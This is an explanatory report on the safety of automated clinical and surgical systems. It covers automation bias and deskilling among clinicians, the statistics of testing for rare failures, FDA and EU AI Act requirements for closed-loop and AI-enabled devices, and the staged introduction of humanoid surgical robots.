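After adjustment for differences between patients, neither group changed significantly between the first and last phases. For the experienced endoscopists, the confidence interval includes a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, so the study doesn't rule out a moderate loss of skill. Some inexperienced endoscopists also did very few colonoscopies in the last phase, and ordinary learning over nearly two years could have hidden a loss.

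The two studies addressed different questions, because the Norwegian endoscopists had stopped using the software, whereas the Polish ones were still using it on other days. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may disappear once the software is gone. If so, the Polish design is more relevant to takeover, because a supervisor who has to take over has normally been relying on the machine until that moment.

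*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, by Okumura and colleagues, also examined endoscopists who continued to use the software for some patients. In 4,712 matched colonoscopies, half with the software and half without, unaided detection did not decline, and it improved among endoscopists who had started with high detection rates. Pedersen and colleagues note that this improvement may come from experience, since the study ran for three years.

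Learning with the software may also help beginners. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) found that trainees who had learned with it later did better colonoscopies on their own than trainees who had learned without it. The study included only six endoscopists, so a few talented people in one group could explain the result.

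Together, these studies indicate that polyp-detection software is unlikely to cause a large and lasting loss of skill, but a temporary loss remains possible. They offer less reassurance about robots, because an endoscopist using the software still steers the instrument and searches the bowel, while a surgeon who watches a robot cut gets no practice in cutting.

These comparisons also measure skill only in colonoscopies done with the software off. An endoscopist who has lost none of that skill could still miss a polyp while using the software if it failed to mark the polyp.

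### Reviewing afterwards

Review allows more time, and the Boston hospital could spend several weeks tracing the cause of its false antiplatelet alerts. But reviewers need a record of what happened, and memory is unreliable. *Implementing a tool for structured postoperative team debriefing to improve surgical safety* describes an Amsterdam project that compared what the OR Black Box recorded during keyhole operations with what the team reported in a discussion afterwards. Such a comparison shows which events a team would never have brought up. In *Implementing structured team debriefing using a Black Box in the operating room*, van Dalen, Jansen and colleagues (2020) surveyed how satisfied teams were with these discussions, which matters because a busy team will soon drop a meeting it finds useless.

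Even short conversations without a recording can cover situation awareness and what people intend to change. *Okay, let's talk* analysed 104 brief discussions in operating rooms. Situation awareness came up in 94 of them, and 69 of those included predicting or thinking ahead. One surgeon recalled that the anaesthesia nurse had mentioned heavy bleeding when she put in the drip, so the surgeon began the operation gently. In 54 of the 104 discussions, somebody said what they intended to do differently, but the study did not establish whether they did it.

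An automated system's log should include what the machine measured, what it recommended and what the clinician did. Without the recommendation, a reviewer can't tell whether the clinician made a mistake or accepted the machine's.

### Does a human in the loop make a system safe?

The mammogram experiment shows that a machine's wrong suggestion makes a person more likely to be wrong too. This weakens the usual argument for human oversight, which is that a person will catch the machine's errors. Oversight would work very well if the person's mistakes were independent of the machine's. If each was wrong in 10% of cases, both would be wrong in only 1%. Because the machine's errors make the person's more likely, both will be wrong more often than that.

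The person can also spoil a correct answer. Let *e* be the share of cases in which the machine is wrong, *c* the share of its errors that the person corrects and *w* the share of its right answers that the person replaces with wrong ones. The final error rate is then

$$e(1 - c) + (1 - e)w$$

The person improves on the machine only if *ec* is greater than (1 − *e*)*w*, where *e* is the machine's error rate, *c* is the share of its errors that the person corrects, and *w* is the share of its correct suggestions that the person replaces with wrong answers. In the mammogram experiment, 30% of the machine's suggestions were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists corrected about 20% of the wrong suggestions and replaced about 20% of the correct ones with wrong answers, for a final error rate of 38%. Moderately experienced radiologists had an error rate of 36%, and only the very experienced ones did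 slightly better than the machine, at 29%.

These numbers shouldn't be taken too literally. Radiologists often disagree about BI-RADS categories, and a rating one step off may not affect the patient. Clinicians who knew that a machine was right 99% of the time would probably also overrule it less often. They would then change fewer right answers to wrong ones, but they would be less likely to catch the remaining errors.

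The argument is much stronger when the person has information that the machine lacks. The anaesthetists in the spinal operation found the burned side tube because they could inject air and inspect the equipment by hand, and had enough time to do so. A supervisor who sees only the machine's display and has two seconds to respond has neither advantage, even if the law requires their presence.

A human supervisor is therefore best seen as another component of the system, whose performance needs testing like that of any other. The tests should include cases in which the machine is wrong, because only those can show whether the supervisor catches its errors.

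### Better displays and explanations

One remedy is to show supervisors why the machine reached its conclusion. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* argues that explanations can help physicians verify a diagnosis, but that earlier studies mostly measured whether the diagnosis was right and ignored how the explanation's format affects physicians. The evidence for explanations in general is mixed. According to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, they don't reliably reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong recommendations. This is plausible for language models that invent a mechanism to make a contradictory finding fit their conclusion.

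People defer more to a machine when its answer is hard to check, so a display that makes checking easier may work better than one that gives reasons for an answer. For a suspected embolism, it could show the carbon dioxide trace, blood pressure and ventilator volume side by side. AlertWatch, which presents measurements in roughly this way, was associated with better ventilator settings but almost no reduction in low blood pressure. The type of signal also matters. Pedersen and colleagues report that some endoscopists found the polyp software's sound especially disturbing, while the box it drew around a polyp did not bother them in the same way.

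### Uncertainty signals

A machine could also flag uncertain recommendations for its supervisor. The benefit depends on whether its errors fall among the recommendations it flags. In an invented example, a system gives 1,000 recommendations, 50 of them wrong, and clinicians normally catch 20 of the 50. When the system starts to flag 100 recommendations as uncertain, clinicians examine these closely and catch 80% of the errors among them, but they check the rest less carefully and catch only 20% of the errors there.

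If the flagged group contains 30 of the 50 errors, clinicians catch 28, which is more than they catch with no signal. If it contains only 10, they catch 16, which is fewer.

The confident errors on the mARC-QA questions and the example of the burned tube suggest that the second case is realistic for unexpected events. Uncertainty signals should be more useful for blurred images and missing data, where the machine has some sign that its input is poor.

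### Simulation training

As automation becomes more reliable, its supervisors get less practice at rescuing it. If a robot needs rescue in one of every 200 operations on average, a surgeon who supervises 200 a year has more than a one-in-three chance of performing no rescues that year, but could practise ten in an afternoon on a simulator.

The evidence that training improves oversight is suggestive at best. The report on the voice-based diagnostic system cites work in which physicians seemed to benefit more from language models when they were also trained to use them. That shows a benefit from using good advice, which may not carry over to rejecting bad advice. Dratsch and colleagues established trust with only ten correct suggestions. A training course could instead plant errors among the first suggestions, and researchers could then measure whether clinicians catch more of the later errors.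 They would also need to retest the clinicians after several months of working with a machine that is nearly always right.

### Staffing

Sharing the monitoring among more people did not measurably improve outcomes in TECTONICS, the largest test of this idea. A second person who looks at the same machine output as the first is also less independent than they seem. The check would be stronger if one clinician formed an opinion before seeing the machine's suggestion, though this takes longer and is impractical in an emergency.

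Hospitals may be tempted to go in the other direction and use automation to let one person supervise several rooms. Suppose each of four rooms needs the supervisor for five minutes an hour, at random times. When one room calls, the chance that at least one of the other three also needs attention at that moment is

$$1 - \left(\frac{11}{12}\right)^3 \approx 0.23$$

or nearly one in four. An emergency that occupies the supervisor for half an hour would leave the other three rooms without one for all of that time.

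## How much testing is enough, and what regulators require

When a supervisor may be busy in another room, patients depend more on the machine's own reliability, which somebody has to measure beforehand. Suppose a system has handled *n* independent events without a failure. If its true failure rate is *p*, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest failure rate that would still produce a clean record 5% of the time is

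$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

To show with 95% confidence that a system fails in fewer than 1 of 1,000 events, testers need to observe about 3,000 events with no failures, an approximation statisticians call the rule of three. If the event happens once in 10,000 operations, they would have to follow about 30 million operations. That would take about 15 years at a hundred hospitals that each performed 20,000 operations a year.

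A single failure raises the requirement to about 4,700 events. If the developers then fix the fault, they have a new system, and strictly speaking the count starts again.

The right target depends on what the system does. A detector that backs up an attentive anaesthetist may be worth having even if it misses one event in ten. Thirty events without a miss would show that it does at least that well, and the hundred hospitals could collect them in about two months. A machine that acts by itself needs a stricter target, and testers must also count harmful actions in operations where nothing was wrong. Evidence about harmful actions comes quickly, because 30,000 operations without one would show that the rate is below 1 in 10,000. Testers can therefore learn from routine use that a machine seldom causes emergencies long before they learn whether it can handle them.

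### Simulated patients and injected faults

Researchers can simulate 3,000 gas embolisms in a day using a computer model of a patient. The FDA's *Technical Considerations for Medical Devices with Physiologic Closed-Loop Control Technology* (2023) describes two ways to test a device on a simulated patient. In entirely virtual testing, the patient, sensor, controller and pump are all simulated. In hardware-in-the-loop testing, the real device treats a simulated patient. Signal generators supply the sensor readings, and the pump's output goes back into the patient model. This method can reveal hardware limits, but the test equipment adds its own delays, which the testers have to measure.

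Both methods assume that the simulated patient responds as a real one would. The rule of three gives an upper limit only for the failure rate in the simulator, and the real rate may be higher by as much as the simulator is wrong. The generated endoscope video described earlier overestimated success by 14 percentage points, so no number of failure-free runs in it could support a claim of 1 failure in 1,000. The FDA recommends comparing the patient model with independent data. It also expects that manufacturers will generally use one model to design the controller and another, often more detailed, to evaluate it. Otherwise the controller would be tested only on the physiology that its designers assumed.

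Testers can also inject faults, as ActOR's developers did, for example by disconnecting a sensor or making a pump deliver too little. They then don't have to wait for rare faults, because they can produce a fault that occurs once in 10,000 operations in every test. But they have to think of the fault and reproduce it accurately. Disconnecting a cuff gauge would not reproduce the case of the burned tube, in which the gauge kept giving a normal reading. Faults can also occur together, and 20 single faults give 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three.

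### Covering scenarios, and the share left over

Testers can also list the factors that matter, such as the type of operation and the patient's age, and test combinations of them. Ten factors with three settings each have 59,049 combinations, but about 15 well-chosen tests include every pair of settings. Those tests are enough if each failure comes from one factor or from two together. They may miss a failure that needs three factors at once or one that involves a factor not on the list.

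However long the list of emergencies, some future ones will not be on it. Let *w*ᵢ be the share of emergencies of kind *i*, *u*ᵢ the limit that testing has put on the failure rate for that kind, and *w*₀ the share of emergencies of kinds that nobody listed. Then

$$P(\text{failure}) \le \sum_i w_i u_i + w_0$$

The statistician I. J. Good, building on an idea of Alan Turing's, showed how to estimate *w*₀ from past records. The estimate is the number of kinds of event that occurred exactly once, divided by the total number of events. For example, if a group of hospitals listed every kind of emergency among its last 1,000 emergencies, and 20 of those kinds occurred only once, about 2% of future emergencies would be of a kind not on the list.

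Even if the system fails in fewer than 1 of 1,000 emergencies of the known kinds, the upper limit on its failure rate across all emergencies is about 2.1%. More tests on the known kinds can't bring that limit below 2%. Lowering it further would require evidence that the system responds safely to unfamiliar events. The estimate also depends on how finely the records are sorted, since a hospital that files every breathing problem under one heading will have few unique events.

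### Proofs and staged release

A formal proof, such as the one about virtual fixtures, covers every case in its model, but testers still have to check the model's assumptions. This can let them measure common events instead of rare ones. For example, if a proof shows that a robot can cross a boundary only when its position estimate is wrong by more than a millimetre, testers can measure position errors in ordinary operations rather than wait for injuries.

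Staged release starts where a failure would do little harm. A hospital can run a system silently, then show its advice to staff, and later let it act on a few low-risk cases under close supervision. After 300 supervised operations without a serious failure, the rule of three puts the failure rate below 1% with 95% confidence. But if the rate were just below 1%, the next 3,000 operations would contain about 30 serious failures, so each stage needs a rule for stopping early.

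This approach assumes that later hospitals resemble the first ones and that staff notice failures. Staff may not notice them, as the missing amiodarone alerts show. A silent run also can't test how clinicians respond to the advice.

### What the main documents ask for

In the United States, the FDA reviews most higher-risk devices before sale and publishes guidance on the evidence it expects, though manufacturers may satisfy the law in another way. In the European Union, the Medical Device Regulation is binding, and independent organisations called notified bodies check most higher-risk devices. The AI Act adds duties for high-risk artificial intelligence.

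| Document | Date | Foreseeable faults | Events nobody foresaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDA closed-loop guidance | Final, September 2023 | Tests under foreseeable worst-case conditions | Limits on treatment, fallback modes, logs |
| IEC 60601-1-10, a standard for closed-loop controllers | Edition 1.2, 2020 | Analysis of likely disturbances | Fallback modes, alarms, logs |
| FDA decision-support guidance | Revised January 2026 | No FDA review of exempt software | The clinician's own judgement |
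| FDA guidance on AI-enabled devices | Draft, January 2025 | Tests on representative patients, with results by subgroup | Monitoring in use |
| FDA guidance on predetermined change plans | Final, December 2024 | Tests agreed in advance for each planned change | Changes outside the plan may need a new review |
| EU Medical Device Regulation | In application since May 2021 | Control of known and foreseeable hazards, including single faults | Surveillance and incident reports |
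| AI Act, Articles 14 and 15 | For most AI-enabled devices, from 2 August 2028 | Resilience to errors and faults | A person who can detect anomalies and stop the system |

None of these documents sets a general failure rate such as 1 in 1,000. Manufacturers have to decide what risk is acceptable and justify that decision, so two similar products can reach the market with very different amounts of evidence.

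### Closed-loop devices

The FDA's closed-loop guidance covers devices that control a physiological measurement, such as propofol controllers. The FDA says manufacturers should test these devices with sensor noise, lost signals, failed pumps and patients who respond unusually strongly or weakly. For a brain monitor, it mentions interference from electrocautery and from other drugs.

Developers can't write tests for events they didn't foresee, so the FDA also recommends protections that don't depend on what caused the problem. One is a cap on the rate or total amount of treatment, which works even if the controller's assessment of the situation is completely wrong. Another is a simpler fallback mode that the device switches to when it detects a fault. If a sensor comes off, for example, a pump might continue at a preset rate and alert the anaesthetist. The display should then show how much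 drug the patient has received, recent vital signs and the reason for the switch. IEC 60601-1-10 has clauses on the same protections, and the FDA recommends following it or an equivalent method.

Another recommendation is that the device should warn the user when it has delivered treatment at the maximum rate for longer than expected without reaching its target. This warning would help in the case of the dislodged propofol drip without needing a rule about drips. It would also be triggered by an empty syringe or a faulty brain monitor that read too high.

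The FDA also recognises that a controller can hide a patient's decline by keeping a vital sign steady. In the guidance, the agency therefore asks manufacturers to make changes in treatment visible, so that an anaesthetist can notice when a patient needs more and more of a drug to maintain normal blood pressure.

If a manufacturer's instructions make the user responsible for recognising an emerging danger and intervening, the manufacturer should provide test results showing that this safeguard is adequate. The FDA adds that simulator tests may not predict automation-related errors, so some testing may have to take place during real care. Trainees may also need to experience automation failures and their own complacency in practice sessions.

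These recommendations are unusually specific and address most of the weaknesses that the studies of human supervisors found, but their scope is narrow. A robot that cuts tissue counts as a closed-loop device in this sense only if it controls a physiological measurement. For machine learning, the FDA specifically asks only for a description of the model and its data, and it advises manufacturers to discuss their test plans with the agency.

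### Decision-support software

US law exempts some advisory software from regulation as a medical device. According to Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026), the exemption dates from the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 and does not cover software that analyses medical images or signals. It would therefore not apply to the Hypotension Prediction Index, which analyses the arterial pressure wave, or to the models that interpret surgical video.

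Exempt software must also let clinicians "independently review the basis for the recommendations" so that they don't rely primarily on the software, according to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026). The FDA's current interpretation is in its *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), which replaced a 2022 version. Critics, including the chairman of the Senate health committee, had argued that the earlier version imposed conditions that were not in the statute.

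The FDA will ease enforcement for certain software that recommends a single diagnosis or treatment, according to the National Law Review's *Ringing in the New Year with Digital Health* (2026). In *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, Gonzalez and Newberger (2026) write that the agency made this change without asking for public comment. They add that the FDA's commissioner presented it as promoting innovation in artificial intelligence, although the revised text does not specifically mention artificial intelligence.

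The exemption depends more on the software's input than on how dangerous a wrong answer would be. If an anaesthetist types "carbon dioxide is falling and so is the blood pressure" into a language model, the software might be exempt. If the same model reads the capnograph's signal directly, it is probably a device, even though a wrong answer would be just as dangerous to the patient in both cases.

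The requirement for independent review is also weaker than it sounds, because it requires only that clinicians be able to check the basis for a recommendation, not that they do so. In the mammogram experiment, radiologists could see the whole image and still gave the wrong rating in most cases where the suggestion was wrong. The FDA wants evidence that supervisors of closed-loop devices can intervene, but exempt advisory software can reach the operating room without any such evidence.

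Sheppard Mullin's *“Deregulation” on the Menu* (2026) reports that the FDA withdrew its 2017 guidance on the clinical evaluation of medical software the day after the revision. Manufacturers of regulated software still have to show that it is safe and effective, but they have one fewer guidance document on how to do so. The timing is unfortunate because missing clinical studies have been associated with later recalls.

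### Devices that contain a trained model

In its draft guidance on AI-enabled devices, the FDA asks manufacturers to describe the model, its training data and its test data, and to plan how to monitor the model's performance in use. The closed-loop guidance leaves out these topics, but the draft shows only what the agency was considering in January 2025.

A predetermined change plan lets a manufacturer update a model without a new application each time. The plan describes the intended changes, their risks and the tests each new version must pass. For example, a manufacturer might get approval in advance to retrain a bleeding detector on video from a new endoscope, provided its sensitivity stayed above a set limit on a separate test set. Teaching the detector to recognise burns as well would probably fall outside the plan and need a new application.

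Such plans suit distribution shift that someone expects, such as a new camera, but they can't include a test for a change nobody has thought of. The FDA changed several of its digital-health policies in 2026, so manufacturers should check for newer versions of both documents.

### European device law and the AI Act

The Medical Device Regulation requires manufacturers to control known and foreseeable hazards and to reduce the risk from a single fault in an electronic system. It places closed-loop systems that largely determine a patient's treatment in Class III, the highest risk class. After a device goes on sale, the manufacturer must collect evidence about its use and report serious incidents to the authorities within 15 days, and deaths within 10.

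Article 14 of the AI Act, on human oversight, requires that supervisors be able to understand the system's limits, detect anomalies and unexpected performance, disregard or override its output, and stop it in a safe state. Providers must also enable supervisors to stay aware of automation bias, though awareness may not help much. The article sets no minimum share of errors that a supervisor must catch.

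Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be accurate, robust and secure throughout their life. They must be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its surroundings, for example through backups. In principle this includes unforeseen faults, but a manufacturer can't test for "as resilient as possible" without a technical standard that defines it.

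These articles don't yet apply to medical devices. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the dates set by the Omnibus, the amending law of July 2026. High-risk systems embedded in regulated products must comply from 2 August 2028, and stand-alone high-risk systems in fields such as employment from 2 December 2027. Taylor Wessing's *Update AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* explains that the date for devices was previously 2 August 2027 and was delayed partly because technical standards were needed. From August 2028, manufacturers will have to meet both the AI Act and device law.

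The AI Act exempts systems already on the market from its new duties until their design changes significantly. A manufacturer that starts selling a robot before August 2028 may therefore avoid those duties by leaving the design largely unchanged. This protects hospitals from losing equipment, but it could discourage manufacturers from making substantial safety improvements.

### Rules, frozen models, updated models and language models

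The evidence that makes sense for a system depends partly on whether anyone can read it and partly on how often it changes:

| System | Main evidence before use | What can make the evidence out of date |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rule set | Inspection of every rule, support for it from clinical studies, and tests on both sides of each limit | New drug codes, equipment or guidelines |
| Frozen model | Tests on patients from several other hospitals, with enough examples of each event | New patients or equipment |
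| Updated model | The same tests for each version, and a comparison with the previous version | Every update |
| General language model | Tests of one named task with a fixed version, fixed instructions and typical inputs | A new version, new instructions or another task |

Even a rule taken directly from a clinical study may need new evidence when a machine applies it. In the FDA's example, staff in a study adjusted an infusion once an hour according to a table. A controller could follow the same table but adjust the infusion more often, perhaps before the patient had responded to the last change. The study would not show that this controller was safe, even if it applied the table correctly.

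A frozen model needs more test cases than a rule set because nobody can check the model by reading it. An advantage of freezing the model is that all the evidence concerns the same version. Most published benchmark scores for surgical video fall well short of the requirements in the table.

Collecting 3,000 new events after every model update would be impractical, but developers can run the old and new versions on the same stored cases. If the two versions give the same answer in all of 3,000 independent cases, they probably disagree in fewer than 1 in 1,000, which would make the new version's failure rate at most 0.1 percentage points higher. If they disagree on some cases, experts need to review only those. But if developers reuse the same cases for many updates, the model may slowly become fitted to them.

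Device law is particularly hard to apply to a general language model because it regulates products by their intended use, and a company that sells a model for writing, programming and conversation may make no medical claims for it. The duties usually fall on whoever turns the model into a medical product, and the AI Act can treat a company that gives a general system a high-risk purpose as the system's provider. That company may not know what data the model was trained on, and the supplier may replace the model whenever it chooses.

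No finite test can validate such a model for everything a clinician might ask. A vendor could instead limit it to one task, such as suggesting causes for a fall in carbon dioxide, and test that. Covering 50 kinds of emergency with 3,000 cases each would take 150,000 cases. Written cases make a test of this size feasible, but they don't measure how the model performs on what a hurried anaesthetist types.

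### Monitoring after approval

Testing before approval can't establish how often rare failures occur, so some of the evidence has to come from use after approval. If a device fails seriously in 1 of 10,000 operations, it takes about 30,000 operations to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. A hospital that uses the device in 1,000 operations a year would need 30 years to reach that number, while a hundred such hospitals pooling their records would need less than four months.

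Pooling works only if the hospitals count every operation and record which software version was running. The FDA recommends that closed-loop devices log mode changes, adjustments, clinicians' interventions and anything else that investigators would need after a failure. The same log could reveal problems before anyone is hurt. If anaesthetists at one hospital switch off a controller five times as often as those at other hospitals, that hospital's patients, equipment or training probably differ.

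Someone must also have the authority and the duty to act on the monitoring results. A manufacturer has the engineers and the data from many hospitals, but it may lose money by finding a fault. A hospital has less reason to hide a fault but sees fewer cases. An independent registry could combine their records, but this would add administrative work and raise difficult privacy questions.

### The case for reform and the case against

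Granados, Dasgupta and colleagues argue in *Evolving surgical teams in the age of artificial intelligence and robotics* (*Frontiers in Science*, 2026) that regulation has fallen behind surgical robots. According to the journal's summary, *AI-embodied surgical robots can revolutionize surgery*, regulators authorise a technology in the form a company submits, but a robot with adaptive software may change after approval. The researchers call for changes to licensing, device classes, monitoring and standards.

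Under the usual American route to market, known as 510(k), a manufacturer shows that a new device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. Granados and colleagues argue that several small steps of this kind can lead to a robot very different from the first. They suggest that more autonomous robots may have to move from the middle risk class to the highest. For adaptive systems, they want standard protocols for updates, spot checks by regulators, audit trails and automatic checks for declining performance. They also want incident databases to have categories for failures specific to artificial intelligence.

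The proposals on monitoring have the strongest support. In the TruDi case, records of the software version and the raw tracking data would have made it much easier to find out whether the added machine learning had contributed to any injury.

Two of their other ideas are less convincing. They favour software that gives the surgeon several options with probabilities and lets the surgeon choose. This makes responsibility clearer, but a surgeon who sees the software's top-ranked option first may find it hard to judge the others independently. They also expect studies of past records to replace some randomised trials. But the Hypotension Prediction Index looked very good in a comparison with a registry, while the randomised trial in Cleveland found no benefit.

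Others argue that device law already covers these products and that a second set of rules is unnecessary. MedDeviceGuide's *EU AI Act Omnibus Amendment 2026* reports that Germany and its allies wanted device law to be the main law for artificial intelligence in medical devices. The European Parliament supported a similar change in March 2026, according to IPN's *EU “Digital Omnibus on AI”*. The argument is reasonable because device law already requires risk management, clinical evaluation and surveillance, and a manufacturer that has to document the same hazard twice has less time to test for it.

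This side lost its main point in the final negotiations. Mondaq's *EU AI Act Omnibus provisional deal announced* reports that the deal exempted machinery, but not medical devices, from direct application of the AI Act. The *AI Digital Health Newsletter* (2026) from MedTech Europe, the industry's trade association, also reports that the deal left devices under parallel requirements, but the association welcomes the later date, which it had requested.

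The FDA's closed-loop guidance partly supports opponents of a second law, because the agency wrote detailed advice on fallback modes and human supervisors under existing device law. But nothing as detailed exists for a robot that decides where to cut. Broad device duties have not filled that gap, and the AI Act's broad wording won't either. Surgical robots most need an agreed set of tests, which regulators and standards bodies could write under either law.

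In a commentary on the *Frontiers* article, Russell Taylor of Johns Hopkins University proposes using models of the individual patient to keep a robot's actions within protective boundaries, a safeguard that such tests could check. A standard could specify how accurate the model must be and what the robot must do when the tissue no longer matches it.

### Introducing humanoid robots in stages

Deciding how much testing is enough is harder for humanoid robots because their appeal is that they can do many jobs. In *Humanoid Robots as First Assistants in Endoscopic Surgery*, Cho, Mangulabnan and colleagues (2026) dealt with this by first testing whether the robot's body could do the work while a person controlled it, and leaving autonomy for later.

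Their robot, a Unitree G1 strapped to a chair, held the endoscope while an experienced surgeon opened a sinus deep behind a cadaver's nose. A researcher with a headset and hand controllers moved the robot's arm and talked to the surgeon throughout. The picture stayed steady. The surgeon completed the procedure and called the robot's performance better than expected but "nowhere near the quality" of a human assistant's.

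The surgeon saw signs in the picture that the endoscope was pressing too hard on the tissue, which could injure a living patient. The controls gave the operator no sense of touch, so the cause may be the robot, the controls or the operator's lack of practice. The endoscope also took up the middle of the narrow passage, where the surgeon needed room for instruments.

Cho and colleagues think the best early uses are diagnostic endoscopy and handing instruments to the surgeon. An assistant that anticipates the surgeon's needs would come later. Before any clinical use, they want better force control, warnings before a fault and a controlled way to abort.

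The order is sensible, because a dropped instrument usually does less harm than an endoscope pushed into tissue near the brain. But each stage needs its own evidence. After one successful cadaver procedure, the failure rate could still be as high as 95%, at 95% confidence. Success under human control also provides no evidence of the robot's situation awareness, because the operator did all the perceiving and deciding.

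UCLH (2024), a London hospital trust, describes a broader framework for deciding when to move from one stage to the next. This international consensus on introducing increasingly autonomous surgical robots considers patients and hospitals as well as clinicians and developers. It adapts an established sequence for surgical innovation that runs from early development through comparative studies to long-term monitoring. For humanoids, this would mean comparing the robot with a human assistant before hospitals adopted it widely.

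Other researchers have already gone beyond cadavers and operated on live animals. UC San Diego's *Surgeons Use Teleoperated Humanoid Robots to Perform Live Surgery* describes these operations, which used remotely controlled humanoids. One of the researchers, Michael Yip, imagines sending such robots to remote communities and search-and-rescue sites, where staff are scarce. The need is greatest there, but few people would be present to take over if the connection failed or the patient started to bleed. A staged introduction would reach those places last, after the robot had worked in hospitals with a full team present.

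Even an emergency stop needs separate tests for each task. The surgeon in the cadaver study wanted the robot to withdraw safely after a fault, but also pointed out that surgery can't continue without the endoscope. During a diagnostic examination, withdrawal ends the procedure and probably does no harm. If an artery is bleeding, withdrawal takes away the surgeon's view of it, and holding still until a person can take the endoscope may be safer.
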